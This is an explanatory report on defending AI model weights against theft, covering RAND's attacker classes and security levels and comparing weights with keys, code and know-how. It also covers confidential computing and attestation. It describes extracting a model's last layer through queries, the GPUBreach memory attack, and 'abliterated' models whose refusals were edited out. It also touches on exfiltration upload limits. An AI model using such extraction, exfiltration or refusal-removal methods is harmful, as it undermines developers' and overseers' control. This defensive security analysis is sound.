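# What makes AI model weights harder or easier to defend than other secrets

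## What model weights are and what defending them means

Model weights are the numbers that an artificial intelligence model learns in training. Together with the model's code, they determine what it does. The largest models have a trillion or more of these numbers, which are also called parameters. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic sell access to their leading models but keep the weights secret, because anyone with a complete copy can run the model without the company. Defending the weights mainly means keeping others from getting such a copy. The American research organisation RAND (2024) describes the problem at length in *Securing AI Model Weights*, and later work has adopted its terms.

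Most methods for defending model weights come from ordinary computer security, but the weights themselves are less ordinary. A leading model's weights can fill terabytes, which makes copying them easier to notice or stop. However, a company that wants customers must keep the weights loaded on machines that answer requests from the internet around the clock, which limits how far it can lock them away. RAND took both the size of the weights and the need to keep them online as starting assumptions.

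### How training produces the weights

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its code turns a stretch of text into numbers, combines those numbers with the weights through many layers of multiplication and addition, and ends with a probability for every token that could come next. Before training, the weights hold random values and the probabilities are useless. Training software runs the model on a passage, compares the prediction with the token that actually follows, and computes a measure of the error, the loss L. For each weight w it then works out how L would change if w rose slightly, and moves w a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

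new w = old w − η × ∂L/∂w

Here ∂L/∂w is the rate at which the loss changes with that weight, and η sets the size of the step. Developers repeat the procedure over trillions of tokens. Nobody picks the individual values, and looking at one reveals almost nothing about its purpose.

In a second stage, developers usually fine-tune the finished model, which means training it further on a smaller body of data so that it follows instructions or handles a particular kind of work. According to NVIDIA's *Mistral Large 3 675B Instruct 2512*, the French company Mistral trained its Mistral Large 3 model from scratch on 3,000 of NVIDIA's H200 processors and then tuned it to follow instructions. Fine-tuning of this sort changes the values of the weights but not how many there are, so each tuned version is another complete set of weights, as large as the first.

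### How large the file is

The storage size follows from two quantities:

size in bytes = number of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

Dividing by eight converts bits to bytes. A model with one trillion parameters at 8 bits each therefore takes one trillion bytes, or 1 terabyte.

Real models have reached that scale. Tech.eu's *Mistral unveils le Chonk, says "significantly outperforms" any open-weight models* (2026) describes Mistral Large 4, unveiled in October 2026, as a one-trillion-parameter model. Mistral (2026) gives the exact total as 1.05 trillion, which comes to 1.05 terabytes at 8 bits per parameter. The company says only 52 billion of these are "active", because the model is a mixture of experts, a design in which each token passes through only a few of many sub-networks. This reduces the computing needed for each token but not the size of the file, since different tokens need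 different sub-networks and whoever runs the model must have them all. Mistral Large 4 is an open-weight model, meaning that its developer lets anyone download the weights, so it shows how large weights can be but not how developers keep them secret.

The other quantity, bits per parameter, can be chosen. Mistral offers the 675-billion-parameter Large 3 in 16-bit, 8-bit and 4-bit versions, which by the formula take about 1.35 terabytes, 675 gigabytes and 340 gigabytes. The 4-bit version is somewhat larger in practice because 4-bit formats also store scaling factors. Storing each parameter in fewer bits, called quantization, somewhat reduces the model's quality.

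### What a copy gives its holder

A customer of a closed model never receives the weights. The customer sends a request to the developer's servers, which run the model and return an answer. Running a trained model to produce outputs is called inference. When inference happens on the developer's machines, the developer can log, screen or refuse each request, or close the customer's account. Anthropic has banned and reported accounts that misused its Claude models, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. It could do so because those models run on a system the company oversees.

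None of that apparatus is in the weights, so the developer can't read logs or close an account when someone runs a copy on their own hardware. Developers also train the model to decline dangerous requests. This second safeguard is part of the weights and is copied with them, but someone who can edit the weights can soon remove it. Peter Garraghan, founder of the AI security company Mindgard, told CBS News that every open-weight model has an "abliterated" version, meaning one with the refusals removed. That is one executive's generalisation, though the model-sharing site Hugging Face lists more than 8,000 models under that search term. The evidence comes from models whose developers released the weights, but a thief with a closed model's weights could edit them in the same way.

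Someone who copies the weights also avoids having to train the model. Mistral trained Large 4 on 3,800 of NVIDIA's Grace Blackwell processors, according to the company's account in Gerke's *Large 4*. Running a finished model takes far fewer processors. Large 3 was trained on 3,000 H200s, but its 8-bit version fits on a single server of H200s, according to Mistral. Besides the weights, RAND says, a thief needs only computing power for inference and knowledge of the model's architecture, the structure into which the numbers fit. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a RAND follow-up on the theft of know-how, describes a stolen weight file as "immediate, deployable capability". The thief can use and fine-tune the model without further research.

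### Where the weights are, from training to installation

During training, the weights are spread across the memory of many processors. At intervals, the software saves a checkpoint, a record of the model's state, to disk or other lasting storage, so that a hardware failure destroys hours of work rather than the whole run. A complete set of weights kept in such storage is a stored copy.

Once the model is good enough to be worth studying, researchers load it to fine-tune it, test it and look for ways to make it cheaper to run. Other employees use it for their own work, often before the public can. When the model is released to the public, the developer or its cloud partners run it on a large group of servers called the inference fleet. Each complete set of weights loaded in memory there, whether on one server or several, is a replica, and more customers mean more replicas. Some models also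 run at a customer's site, where another organisation operates the machines and guards the building.

RAND distinguishes nearly the same environments: training, research, internal deployment, public service and installation on another organisation's premises. It does not treat stored checkpoints as a separate environment, and its research environment covers work on large trained models but not experiments on small ones. Each environment matters because, as RAND points out, a thief can still take the weights from an otherwise comprehensively secured system if a less secure copy exists somewhere else.

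### Confidentiality, integrity and availability

Security specialists divide the protection of information into three aims. Confidentiality means nobody reads or copies the information without permission. Integrity means nobody alters it without permission, for instance by changing a model's weights so that the model misbehaves in response to a secret cue. Availability means the people entitled to use the information can do so when they need to.

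Theft is a failure of confidentiality, so this report focuses on confidentiality. RAND likewise limited its study to the theft, copying or mimicry of weights, while acknowledging that other security aims matter. Those aims can conflict with confidentiality. A spare copy in a second data centre helps a company recover from a fire, but it also gives a thief another place to steal the weights from. At the highest level of protection, RAND wants security always to take priority in such conflicts, even if a critical fault goes unrepaired because engineers may not connect an outside device to the isolated network. A breach of confidentiality can also be harder to notice than an outage or a corrupted file, because the original weights stay in place and keep working.

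### RAND's attackers and security levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts (31 according to its report's conclusion). Eighteen worked or had worked at leading AI organisations, and the rest were government security personnel, security industry figures and insider threat specialists. From these interviews and published sources, RAND compiled 38 attack vectors, each a distinct way for an attacker to get closer to the weights, in nine categories. They range from unpatched software and guessed passwords to bribery, sabotaged supplies and armed break-ins. RAND included a vector if it found a real attack that had used it, if most of the experts who commented thought it new but likely, or if several experts vouched for cases that had never become public.

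RAND then sorted attackers into five classes of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, by the people, time and money behind a single operation. It set a security level for defending against each class.

| Attacker class | Scale of one operation | Budget, up to | Typical attackers | Level meant to stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited expertise, several days | $1,000 | Hobbyists, untargeted attacks | SL1 |
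| OC2 | One capable professional, several weeks | $10,000 | Individual hackers, groups on low-priority jobs | SL2 |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months; or an insider | $1 million | Criminal groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | SL3 |
| OC4 | 100 specialists with state resources, one year | $10 million | Leading state-sponsored groups, many intelligence agencies | SL4 |
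| OC5 | 1,000 specialists years ahead of public knowledge, several years | $1 billion | The few operations that the most capable states rank highest | SL5 |

The third row groups insiders with criminal syndicates. An insider has far less money and skill than a syndicate but has access that the syndicate lacks, and RAND put the two together because stopping either one takes a comparable investment. RAND estimates that the top cyber powers can each mount more than 100 operations of the kind in the fourth row every year. It words its highest level, SL5, more cautiously than the others. A system at SL1 to SL4 "can likely thwart" its class of attacker, while SL5 requires only a plausible claim that the system can do so.

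To decide which defences belonged at each level, the experts scored each vector from 1 to 5 for each class of attacker. Each score was the rough chance that one operation using that vector would succeed against an average technology company with only basic security. The authors first placed defences against each vector at the lowest level whose attackers scored above 1, then adjusted the result in further rounds with the experts. Eight vectors scored 1 for the three weaker classes and higher for OC4 or OC5, so a company worried only about criminals could ignore them.

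The levels are cumulative. SL2 gathers the copies of the weights onto a limited number of monitored systems. SL3 adds restricted interfaces, software that lets staff use the weights with less risk of someone copying them. SL4 moves critical protections into hardware and calls for confidential computing, which keeps data encrypted in memory and proves to outsiders which code is handling it. SL5 requires a completely isolated network for all weights not in production use. The number of independent layers of defence rises from two at SL3 to four at SL4 and eight at SL5.

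All of this rests on expert judgment. RAND did not measure how often attackers break into AI companies. Its documented cases, most of them attacks on other kinds of target, show that a method has worked somewhere, but they don't show how often it works. The scores represent what RAND calls a conceptual "center of mass" of opinion. They are not true averages, because most experts commented on a minority of the vectors and some gave ranges or remarks instead of numbers. RAND probably had no better source. It knew of one leak of a leading model, arguably two. Many of its national-security interviewees also said that the vast majority of the top state operations they were aware of had never become public, so a tally of known cases would understate the threat from the most dangerous attackers.

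Still, the experts disagreed about the upper levels, though they largely agreed on SL1 and SL2. Some thought the SL3 measures sufficient against everyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. They also disagreed about how many employees should have access to the weights and whether limits on output do any good. RAND considered SL5 unattainable in 2024. IFP, a Washington think tank, has since published a proposal from the same team for a national sprint towards it.

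### Why RAND chose the weights

RAND gave two reasons for putting weights ahead of an AI company's other secrets. One is their value, since they embody all the computing, data and improvements in method that went into the model. RAND cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both from 2023. A thief with a copy of the weights needs none of the inputs that a rival would need to reproduce them.

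The other reason is that weights are easier to protect than the alternatives. An architecture is small enough for an engineer to memorise and take elsewhere, and many researchers and engineers need to know it to do their jobs. Training data often comes from public websites or commercial sellers, so the company never had exclusive control of it. Weights are large, and although people use them constantly, most uses do not require anyone to read the whole file. This matters a lot because a company can in principle let thousands of people use the weights while almost nobody can copy them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues draw a similar contrast with know-how, which is scattered across code, documents and people's heads, whereas a company can centralise its weights on secured servers. Both comparisons are with an AI company's other assets, most of which are unusually hard to keep secret.

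## How weights compare with keys, designs, source code and know-how

Security teams have decades of experience protecting other kinds of company secrets, which makes those secrets a useful comparison for model weights. A software company has a signing key, a number it uses to prove that an update came from it. A drinks company may have a secret recipe, and a manufacturer has product designs. Many companies also guard their customer databases and their source code, the human-readable text of their programs.

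The table compares weights, keys, designs, source code and know-how on eight properties that affect how hard a secret is to steal or how much its theft harms the owner. The entries describe typical cases, and a particular company may differ on any of them.

| | Signing key | Recipe or product design | Source code | Customer database | Model weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size | Tens of bytes to a few kilobytes | One page to gigabytes of drawings | Megabytes to gigabytes | Megabytes to terabytes | Hundreds of gigabytes to terabytes |
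| How often the owner uses it | A few times a year to constantly | In every production run | Every working day | Constantly | Constantly, on many servers |
| Who needs to read it | Nobody, with the right hardware | A few people for a recipe, many for a design | Most of the engineers | Many people, one record at a time | Few people, though many use it |
| Whether it sits in one place | Yes, apart from a backup | A recipe can, but a design goes to suppliers | No, engineers keep copies | Mostly, apart from backups and extracts | On servers only, but in many replicas |
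| Whether outsiders can infer it | Not in practice | Often, from the product | Partly, from the finished program | Only if other sources hold the same facts | A small part, from outputs |
| Whether a part is useful | Only if it is nearly all of the key | Often | Yes | Yes | Mostly not |
| Whether the owner can replace it after theft | Yes | No | Only the passwords and keys inside it | Passwords and card numbers, but not birth dates | No |
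| How long it stays valuable | Until the owner revokes it | Decades for a recipe, years for a design | Years, less as the code changes | Years for most personal details | Until better models are easy to get |

### Size, use and the people involved

A modern signing key can be as short as 32 bytes, so a 1-terabyte weight file is about 30 billion times as large. Secrets as small as keys leak by accident. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues repeat an earlier RAND figure that 5.5 of every 1,000 commits (saved changes to a program) on the code-sharing site GitHub contain unprotected passwords, keys or similar secrets. A terabyte of weights is too large to paste into a program by mistake. *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, a post from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, contrasts the size of weights with that of emails and source code, and suggests that size might make weights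 much easier to secure. Of the other secrets in the table, only customer databases regularly approach the same size, and many of them are far smaller. A database that holds a kilobyte on each of a million customers takes up one gigabyte.

But a key's small size also helps its owner. To sign an update, a computer combines the key with a short digital fingerprint of the file. Anyone can check the signature with a matching public key, without learning the secret one. The calculation is small enough to run inside a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that holds the key and outputs only signatures. The key can therefore be in use all day without any employee seeing it.

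Running a large model takes much more hardware than using a cryptographic key. Mistral Large 4 uses 52 billion active parameters for each token, or about 52 gigabytes of weights at 8 bits per parameter, so a complete copy has to sit in the memory of powerful servers while the model runs. In 2024, RAND recommended developing an equivalent of the hardware security module for machine learning, with an interface built for that work.

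The secrets also differ in who has to read them. A company can lock a recipe in a safe and show it to a few people, but it has to send product designs to factories and suppliers. Engineers must read source code to change it, and the usual tools put a full copy on each engineer's machine. A support agent using a customer database needs only one customer's record at a time. Weights are more like the database than the code, because staff can use a model without reading the file. RAND could therefore require, as early as SL2, that weights stay on servers and off laptops, though it still expected researchers at that level to make untracked copies.

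### What outsiders can work out

A rival can study a design by buying the product and taking it apart, and chemists can study a drink's recipe by analysing the drink. Programmers can partly reconstruct source code from the finished program. A signing key resists this sort of inference almost completely. The public key determines the secret one, but if the method is sound, today's computers would take impossibly long to calculate it.

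Weights fall between these cases. A language model's last layer turns an internal list of h numbers, x, into a score for each of the V tokens in its vocabulary:

z = W × x

Here W is a table of weights with V rows and h columns, and z is the list of V scores. V is usually much larger than h. An outsider who collects more than h lists of scores will find that they vary in only h independent directions, and can count those directions to learn h, the model's internal width. The outsider can also recover W from the same lists, except for an unknown h-by-h table that mixes its columns. The outsider can't determine that table because mixing the columns of W and changing x to compensate leaves the scores unchanged.

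*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024) tested this on five OpenAI models, with the company's permission. It found the width of all five, and OpenAI confirmed the numbers were exactly right. The extracted weights differed from the real ones by less than 0.0007 after correcting for the unknown mixing.

This method extracts weights through ordinary queries, but only from the last layer. In a trillion-parameter model with 100,000 possible tokens and a width of 10,000, that layer holds one billion parameters, or 0.1 percent of the total. Outsiders can also train another model to imitate the answers, which gives them some of the original's abilities but none of its weights.

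### What part of a secret is worth

A thief who copies a tenth of a database of ten million customers gets a million complete records, each as useful as it would be in the full set. A single source file may contain the one routine a rival wanted, or a flaw a hacker can exploit. By contrast, a thief with a tenth of a 256-bit key still has far too many possibilities to try, but if only 25 bits are missing, a computer can quickly try the remaining 33 million combinations.

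A tenth of a model's weights is mostly useless for running the model. Each layer takes the previous layer's output as its input, so a thief with a tenth of the layers can't complete the calculation. A thief with a tenth of the numbers from every layer can't complete it either, because every step also uses the missing numbers.

*ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (2026) gives some evidence that a fragment of a model's weights makes it easier to train a replacement. The researchers tried to recover the weights of small image-recognition models by measuring the power that a device drew while running them. They needed 20,000 recordings to extract VGG-11, which has 11 layers, and even 200,000 weren't enough for ResNet-18, which has 21. They then kept the lower layers they had recovered, reset the others to random values and trained the model on up to 50,000 labelled pictures. The more layers they had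 recovered, the fewer pictures they needed to build an equivalent model. A partial copy also helped them make altered images that fooled the original.

So a fraction of the weights can have some value. But ResNet-18 has only about 11 million parameters, and the experiment doesn't show how much a fragment would help someone rebuild a model nearly 100,000 times as large. A thief with a tenth of a trillion-parameter model would still have to train the other 900 billion parameters, which would probably require much of the hardware and data that the theft was meant to replace. A thief with nine-tenths of the model would be in a much stronger position.

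### Why nobody can revoke stolen weights

A stolen signing key is dangerous because other people's computers accept anything signed with it, but the key's owner can make those computers stop accepting it. In July 2023 Microsoft disclosed that hackers based in China had used one of its signing keys to forge login credentials and read customers' email. Microsoft made the key useless to the hackers by blocking credentials signed with it, though they still had the email they had already read.

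Stolen weights work whether or not anyone accepts them. The thief's computer does the same arithmetic with them as the developer's computer would and gets the same results. It never has to contact the developer, so the developer can't switch the copy off. Changing passwords or training a new model doesn't affect the copy either. PromptRiskDB's *Non-decomissionability of models with open weights*, an entry in a database of AI risks, treats leaked and deliberately released models alike in this respect, because in both cases the developer has lost control and cannot retire the model. RAND likewise describes the one or two known leaks of leading models as irreversible.

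*OML* (2024) proposes a way for owners to keep some control over models that run on other people's machines. It points out that the owner of a hosted model can replace it without asking customers. The owner's updates don't reach a stolen copy, so the thief misses any later improvements.

A developer could try to make weights revocable before any leak. Some researchers alter a model so that it works properly only with a secret key, which the owner could give to approved users and change if it leaked. *Preventing AI Misuse: State of the Art Research and Its Flaws*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reviews several such methods. In one, replacing a compromised key requires almost no resources, and each user can have a different key. Its inventors reported that an attacker with a tenth of the original training data made no progress in restoring the locked model by fine-tuning. According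 to the post, though, they had tested only small models and datasets and had not described their method well enough for others to check the claim.

Even if the method works on large models, it protects only against a thief who takes the weights without the key. The developer's servers need both the weights and the key to answer customers, so someone who breaks into one of those servers may get both. Changing the key later will not disable a stolen copy that works with the old one.

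After a customer database is stolen, the company can reset passwords and banks can issue new cards, but nobody can change customers' birth dates or medical histories. A stolen recipe can't be recalled, although a court may stop a competitor from selling products made with it. Courts could also act against a company that openly used stolen weights, but they would have little effect on a foreign intelligence service, or on anonymous users after the file has spread online.

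Competition from newer models eventually reduces the value of stolen weights. A good recipe can sell drinks for a century, whereas a model loses most of its advantage once better ones are easy to get. The developer has some influence over how soon that happens, but it can't disable the stolen copy that way.

### Know-how has no protection from size

Of the secrets compared here, an AI company's own know-how differs most from its weights. In their July 2026 study, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use the term "algorithmic insights" for techniques and design knowledge that make AI systems better or cheaper. These include new network designs and methods for cleaning training data, improving a trained model and running it at lower cost. The definition excludes weights, raw datasets and general knowledge that is already public.

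The team held a two-day workshop in San Francisco in May 2025, with ten experts attending and ten more taking part remotely in their own time. The researchers also interviewed eight experts for 45 minutes each and searched published work for real cases. Participants judged which attacks were feasible for each class of attacker and how well defences would work. The researchers combined these yes-or-no judgments into five-point scores, then looked for levels where the proposed defences seemed too weak or stronger than necessary.

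The result is structured opinion, as in RAND's study of weights. The two studies share some authors, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. Most participants specialised in security and only one had expertise in AI research, which is a weakness in a study of how researchers share ideas.

The team lists 44 attack vectors and counts 38 of them as inherited from the work on weights. The six new ones reflect the change of target from weights to ideas. One is poisoning a model's training data so that the model later reveals insights. The other five are drawing information out of people in conversation, learning it from former employees, looking over someone's shoulder, surveillance inside the building, and surveillance outside it. These five depend on what a spy can see or hear and what a person can remember. A thief could not use them to copy a terabyte of weights, but might use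 them to get a password.

Weights differ from insights on nearly all of the six characteristics that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use to describe an insight. Four affect an insight's security: complexity and size, access, medium, and observability. The other two, transferability and shelf life, affect its value to a thief.

Some insights fit into a few sentences, while others need a training system with tens of thousands of lines of code, which nobody could memorise. But even 50,000 lines of 40 characters take up only 2 megabytes, or one five-hundred-thousandth of a terabyte. Limits on network traffic that might stop a thief from sending out the weights would therefore not stop the theft of this code.

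Access means the number of people who need the secret for their work. Researchers can't apply or improve a method they don't know, and other engineers often need to know it too. Restricted interfaces protect weights, but there is no obvious equivalent for ideas.

Weights and know-how differ in their medium, meaning where the secret exists. Know-how is scattered, so a spy may be able to get the same training method by copying code, stealing a document or talking to someone who knows it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore decided against matching defences to types of insight. RAND's earlier study could examine each environment where weights exist, because weights are files in known places.

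Secrets differ in observability, meaning what outsiders can detect about them. Anyone who uses a reasoning model can see that having a model work through a problem before answering is effective, but a subtle change in training may leave no visible sign. If insiders don't reveal it, knowledge of that change can be safer from outsiders than a model's last layer.

The remaining characteristics concern what a thief gains. Transferability is how easily an insight can be used in other models or on other hardware, whereas a set of weights is one particular model. An insight's shelf life depends partly on how soon someone else has the same idea, which may take only weeks. No rival will independently arrive at the same trillion numbers, but it can train an equally good model.

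The study found no strong link between how valuable an insight is and how easy it is to defend. Its main example is the attention mechanism of the transformer, the design behind today's large language models. Workshop participants said that an idea like this could leak through an overheard phone call or a casual conversation at a party. An insight can be worth more than any single model and still be short enough to write on a napkin, so it lacks what Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call a natural "size defense". More capable models have often had larger files, so the most valuable weights have tended to be hard to move.

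### A working model or the ability to build one

Someone who steals weights gets a finished model, while somewho steals an insight gets help building new ones. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that uses people's ratings of answers to make a model more helpful. Someone who stole the method before it was published would have had no model to run, but could have improved every language model they trained afterwards.

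The study cites an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance in language models halved about every eight months from 2012 to 2023, an efficiency gain of nearly threefold each year. A laboratory that keeps stealing insights could share in these gains without doing the research.

But the thief must be able to use what they steal. A training method is worth little to a criminal group that has no data centre, training data or experienced engineers, unless it can sell the method to someone who has them. More thieves can use weights, because running a model takes far fewer resources than training one. For a state with its own advanced AI laboratory, the insight behind a training method may be worth more than the weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues argue that some insights are strategically more valuable than any single model, though they do not estimate the value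 of either.

Weights can reveal some of the methods behind them. RAND noted in 2024 that a thief might infer a model's architecture from the structure of its weights. Stealing the weights may therefore also give a thief some know-how, but learning a method doesn't provide the weights. This is one reason the 2026 study adds its protections for insights to those for weights. A company might still choose different levels for the two, such as SL4 for its weights and the equivalent of SL2 for its insights.

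At the highest security levels, protecting insights demands more of employees than protecting weights does. The main method is compartmentalisation, dividing knowledge so that few people know all of it. At the equivalent of SL3, this involves formal lists of who may know what. At the equivalent of SL5, nobody may work in more than one of the most sensitive compartments, and the proposed measures include travel restrictions and on-site living quarters. SL5 for weights is also severe, but much of it applies to machines and the rooms that hold them.

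Some of the experts with a background in ordinary cybersecurity doubted the need for soundproofing and shielded rooms, while most of those from intelligence work considered such measures essential for defending against states.

### Are weights "crown jewels"?

RAND's 2024 study calls weights the "crown jewels" of an AI organisation's work. The phrase fits because weights are valuable and their owner can concentrate its defences around them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use the same phrase to warn that companies may not be able to rely on protecting only a few crown jewels when important ideas spread so easily.

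The comparison with jewels is misleading in other ways. The large size of weights is one of their main protections, but jewels fit in a pocket. Every customer request also uses the weights, so they can't sit untouched in a vault for most of the year as jewels can. A signing key in a hardware security module is much more like a jewel, because it is tiny and stays in one guarded device. Its owner can also replace it if someone steals it.

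## Why weights are exposed while a model is running

A company can encrypt its weights when it stores them or sends them over a network, but it has to decrypt them to run the model, because the processors multiply and add the actual numbers. Every replica serving customers therefore holds a usable copy of the weights.

### From the stored file to an answer

Before a model is served, its weights are stored in an encrypted file on a disk or in cloud storage. A separate key management service holds the file's key. When a server starts up, a loading program fetches the file, gets the key and decrypts the weights. It then copies them into the memory of the server's accelerators, the processors that do most of the model's arithmetic. Many accelerators are graphics processing units, or GPUs, such as NVIDIA's H200.

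The weights stay in memory for as long as the server handles requests. When a customer sends a question, the accelerators run it through the model to predict the next token. The server adds that token to the text and runs the model again to predict another. A 500-token answer takes roughly 500 of these passes, and the accelerators read weights from memory in each one.

Because the server reads the weights constantly, it can't leave them encrypted on disk and fetch each one when it needs it. Eight H200s can together read about 38 terabytes a second from their own memory, so they can read the 52 gigabytes of weights that Mistral Large 4 uses for each token in just over a thousandth of a second. A fast solid-state drive reads roughly 10 gigabytes a second and would need about five seconds for every token.

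Encryption in storage and in transit protects the weights only until a program decrypts them to load the model. The security guidance *Deploying AI Systems Securely* recommends encrypting stored weights and keeping the keys in a hardware security module. This protects the keys well, but an intruder who controls a running server may not need them, because the decrypted weights are already in the server's memory.

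University of Toronto's *U of T researchers discover graphics card vulnerability* describes GPUBreach, a proof-of-concept attack that corrupts a GPU's internal records of where data is stored. The attacker can then read or change anything in the GPU's memory, and the attack can spread to the rest of the machine. Encrypting the disk would not stop GPUBreach, because it targets data in memory.

A company could in principle avoid decryption by using homomorphic encryption, which performs calculations on encrypted numbers without decrypting them and produces an encrypted result. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper by the AI security company Pattern Labs and Claude's developer, Anthropic, judged such methods too immature for the scale and speed of AI inference, so it treats full decryption as a requirement.

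### The memory one replica needs

An H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory, so seven of them can't quite hold a 1-terabyte model, but eight can:

7 × 141 = 987 gigabytes

8 × 141 = 1,128 gigabytes

Eight is also the usual number of accelerators in a large AI server, so one replica fits on one server with 128 gigabytes of memory to spare. The server needs this space to store intermediate results from the earlier tokens of each open conversation, known as the key-value cache, so that it doesn't have to recalculate them. Long conversations and many simultaneous customers can fill the spare memory quickly, and a developer may then spread the replica over more accelerators.

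The number of servers a replica needs depends on the hardware and on how many bits the developer uses per parameter. A server with eight of NVIDIA's older H100s, at 80 gigabytes each, has only 640 gigabytes of GPU memory, so the same replica would need two servers. At 4 bits per parameter, it would take about 500 gigabytes and fit on one.

When eight accelerators share the model equally, each holds about 125 gigabytes of weights. An attacker who could read only one would get an eighth of the weights, which is mostly useless for running the model. But one operating system usually controls all eight, so an attacker who takes over the server may be able to collect every part.

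### More customers need more replicas

One server can process many requests at once, because each weight an accelerator reads from memory can be used for several customers' tokens. With enough requests, the server runs out of computing power or memory, and the developer has to load the weights onto another server as well.

The Chinese developer DeepSeek published figures for its own service in early 2025. Over 24 hours, its V3 and R1 models took in 608 billion tokens and produced 168 billion. DeepSeek used about 227 servers on average and 278 at the peak, each with eight accelerators. It divided each copy of a model among several servers, so there were fewer complete copies than servers, but every server held decrypted weights.

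At OpenAI's developer conference in October 2025, chief executive Sam Altman said that the company's interface for software developers was handling 6 billion tokens a minute. That is about 8.6 trillion a day, or 11 times DeepSeek's total. At DeepSeek's rate per server, OpenAI would have needed about 2,500 servers, not counting those for ChatGPT. This estimate is rough because OpenAI's figure covers several models of different sizes and its hardware differs from DeepSeek's.

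A thief needs only one complete copy of the weights. Running the model on more servers may not make it much easier to break in over the internet, since the servers usually run the same software and so have the same flaws. It matters more for physical security, because a larger fleet means more buildings to guard, more technicians who can open a machine, and more deliveries of equipment that someone could have tampered with.

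### Why a large model has no hardware security module

The maker of a hardware security module can seal the processor, memory and signing key in one small case, and the program inside rarely has to change.

Nothing this small can run a trillion-parameter model. The calculation takes several powerful accelerators, which have to exchange intermediate results as each token passes through the layers. Suppose a model has 100 layers and an internal width of 10,000 numbers, stored in 2 bytes each. If its accelerators exchanged one such list per layer while processing 10,000 tokens a second, the traffic would be:

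10,000 × 2 × 100 × 10,000 = 20 billion bytes a second

A connection between chips that carries 20 gigabytes a second could carry an entire 1-terabyte model in 50 seconds. Sealing each chip separately would leave these connections exposed, so designers have to enclose the whole group of chips or encrypt the traffic between them without slowing it much.

RAND described what an equivalent device should do. The weights themselves, not just their decryption key, would exist only inside the protected hardware. The device would run and fine-tune the model but have no function for outputting the weights. The hardware would enforce these limits, so an attacker couldn't remove the limits by tricking the device into accepting new software. RAND also wanted a tamperproof enclosure. It specified "Security Level 6" of the American standard FIPS 140-3, but that standard has only four levels, so the intended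 strength is unclear.

In 2024, RAND expected developers to need many of these devices for each model and knew of none that existed. Several design questions were open. A developer has to add replicas when demand rises, but a device that can copy its weights to another device can also release them. A researcher fine-tuning the model may be able to work out the weights if they can choose any measure of error and see the results. A stricter device would be safer but less useful to the model's developers.

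RAND supported its proposal by citing the keys of root certificate authorities, the organisations whose signatures let browsers recognise genuine websites. Those keys are extremely sensitive and support services that huge numbers of people use. But signing a certificate takes very little computing, so we can learn little from this precedent about whether anyone can build sealed hardware for a large model at a reasonable cost.

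### How confidential computing protects running weights

Confidential computing provides some of the same protection on hardware that companies can already buy. It assumes that an attacker may control everything on a server except a protected area, called a trusted execution environment or enclave. The hardware stops other programs, including the operating system and the hypervisor (the software that divides a server among several users), from reading the enclave's memory. It also turns off debugging tools that could expose the data.

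Early versions of confidential computing protected only a server's central processor. As *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) explains, NVIDIA extended the protection to GPUs with Hopper, the generation that includes the H100. A server now combines two protected areas, one in the central processor and one in the GPUs. Intel's technology for the central processor is TDX, and AMD's is SEV-SNP.

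*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes confidential computing on the generation after Hopper. The hardware encrypts the central processor's memory, the link from there to the GPUs and, on servers with several GPUs, the connections between them. Encrypting the connections between GPUs is essential for a model spread over eight of them, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic had left those connections out of their 2025 design.

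Encryption doesn't protect the weights while the model is computing with them. In the main design that Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe, the weights are unencrypted in the accelerator's private memory, and the hardware blocks access from outside. Confidential computing therefore leaves usable weights on every server running the model, though it makes them much harder for an intruder to reach.

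The developer also needs to know that a distant server really has these protections before sending it the key to the weights. The process for checking this is called attestation:

1. As the enclave starts, the hardware calculates short digital fingerprints of the software loaded into it.
2. The enclave creates a fresh pair of keys, one public and one secret.
3. The hardware signs a document that contains the fingerprints and the public key. It signs with a secret key of its own, which outsiders can trace back to the manufacturer.
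4. The key management service checks the signature and compares the fingerprints with those of the approved program.
5. If everything matches, the service encrypts the key to the weights with the enclave's public key and sends it over. Only the enclave can decrypt it.

An intruder who has copied the encrypted weights and taken over the server's operating system still lacks the key. If the intruder changes the program in the enclave, the program's fingerprints change and the service refuses the request for the key.

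Attestation identifies the program but doesn't show that it is safe. The approved program might contain a bug that leaks the weights, or an attacker might have inserted malicious code while engineers were building it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend keeping the program small and letting every party inspect its source code. They also suggest a reproducible build, so that different parties can compile the same source and check that they get identical programs. When engineers replace a flawed program, they have to remove the old version's access to the key. Otherwise an attacker could run the old version and exploit the flaw.

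Security also depends on where the key management service runs. The cloud company's own service is the most convenient, but a thief who takes over the developer's administrator account could edit the service's rules and decrypt the weights. The developer can instead run the service on its own machine, but must then build secure software and check attestations correctly. The developer can also put the service inside the enclave so that the key never leaves it. RAND requires this for SL4, but some enclaves have no permanent storage, which makes this setup harder to build.

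For SL4, RAND also requires that the enclave run only approved and audited code that outputs nothing except the model's response, and that the hardware resist physical attacks. RAND noted in 2024 that confidential computing on GPUs did not meet the hardware requirement.

### What companies offer and what it costs

Confidential computing for AI has moved quickly from an experiment to a product. In 2024, RAND's experts overwhelmingly supported it but considered the GPU version not yet ready for production. According to a timeline by the security site Unmitigated Risk, the first confidential H100s appeared in 2023, and Microsoft, Google and Amazon were all promoting confidential computing for AI in 2024. In May 2025, Google announced clusters of confidential H100 machines for training and inference.

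Smaller companies sell hardware-based protection specifically for weights. BriefGlance's *Corvex Launches Hardware-Enforced AI Model Protection for Third-Party Clouds* (2026) reports that the cloud company Corvex launched a service in March 2026 that uses Intel's and NVIDIA's technology to hide weights from whoever operates the servers. This is the vendor's claim, not the result of an independent test.

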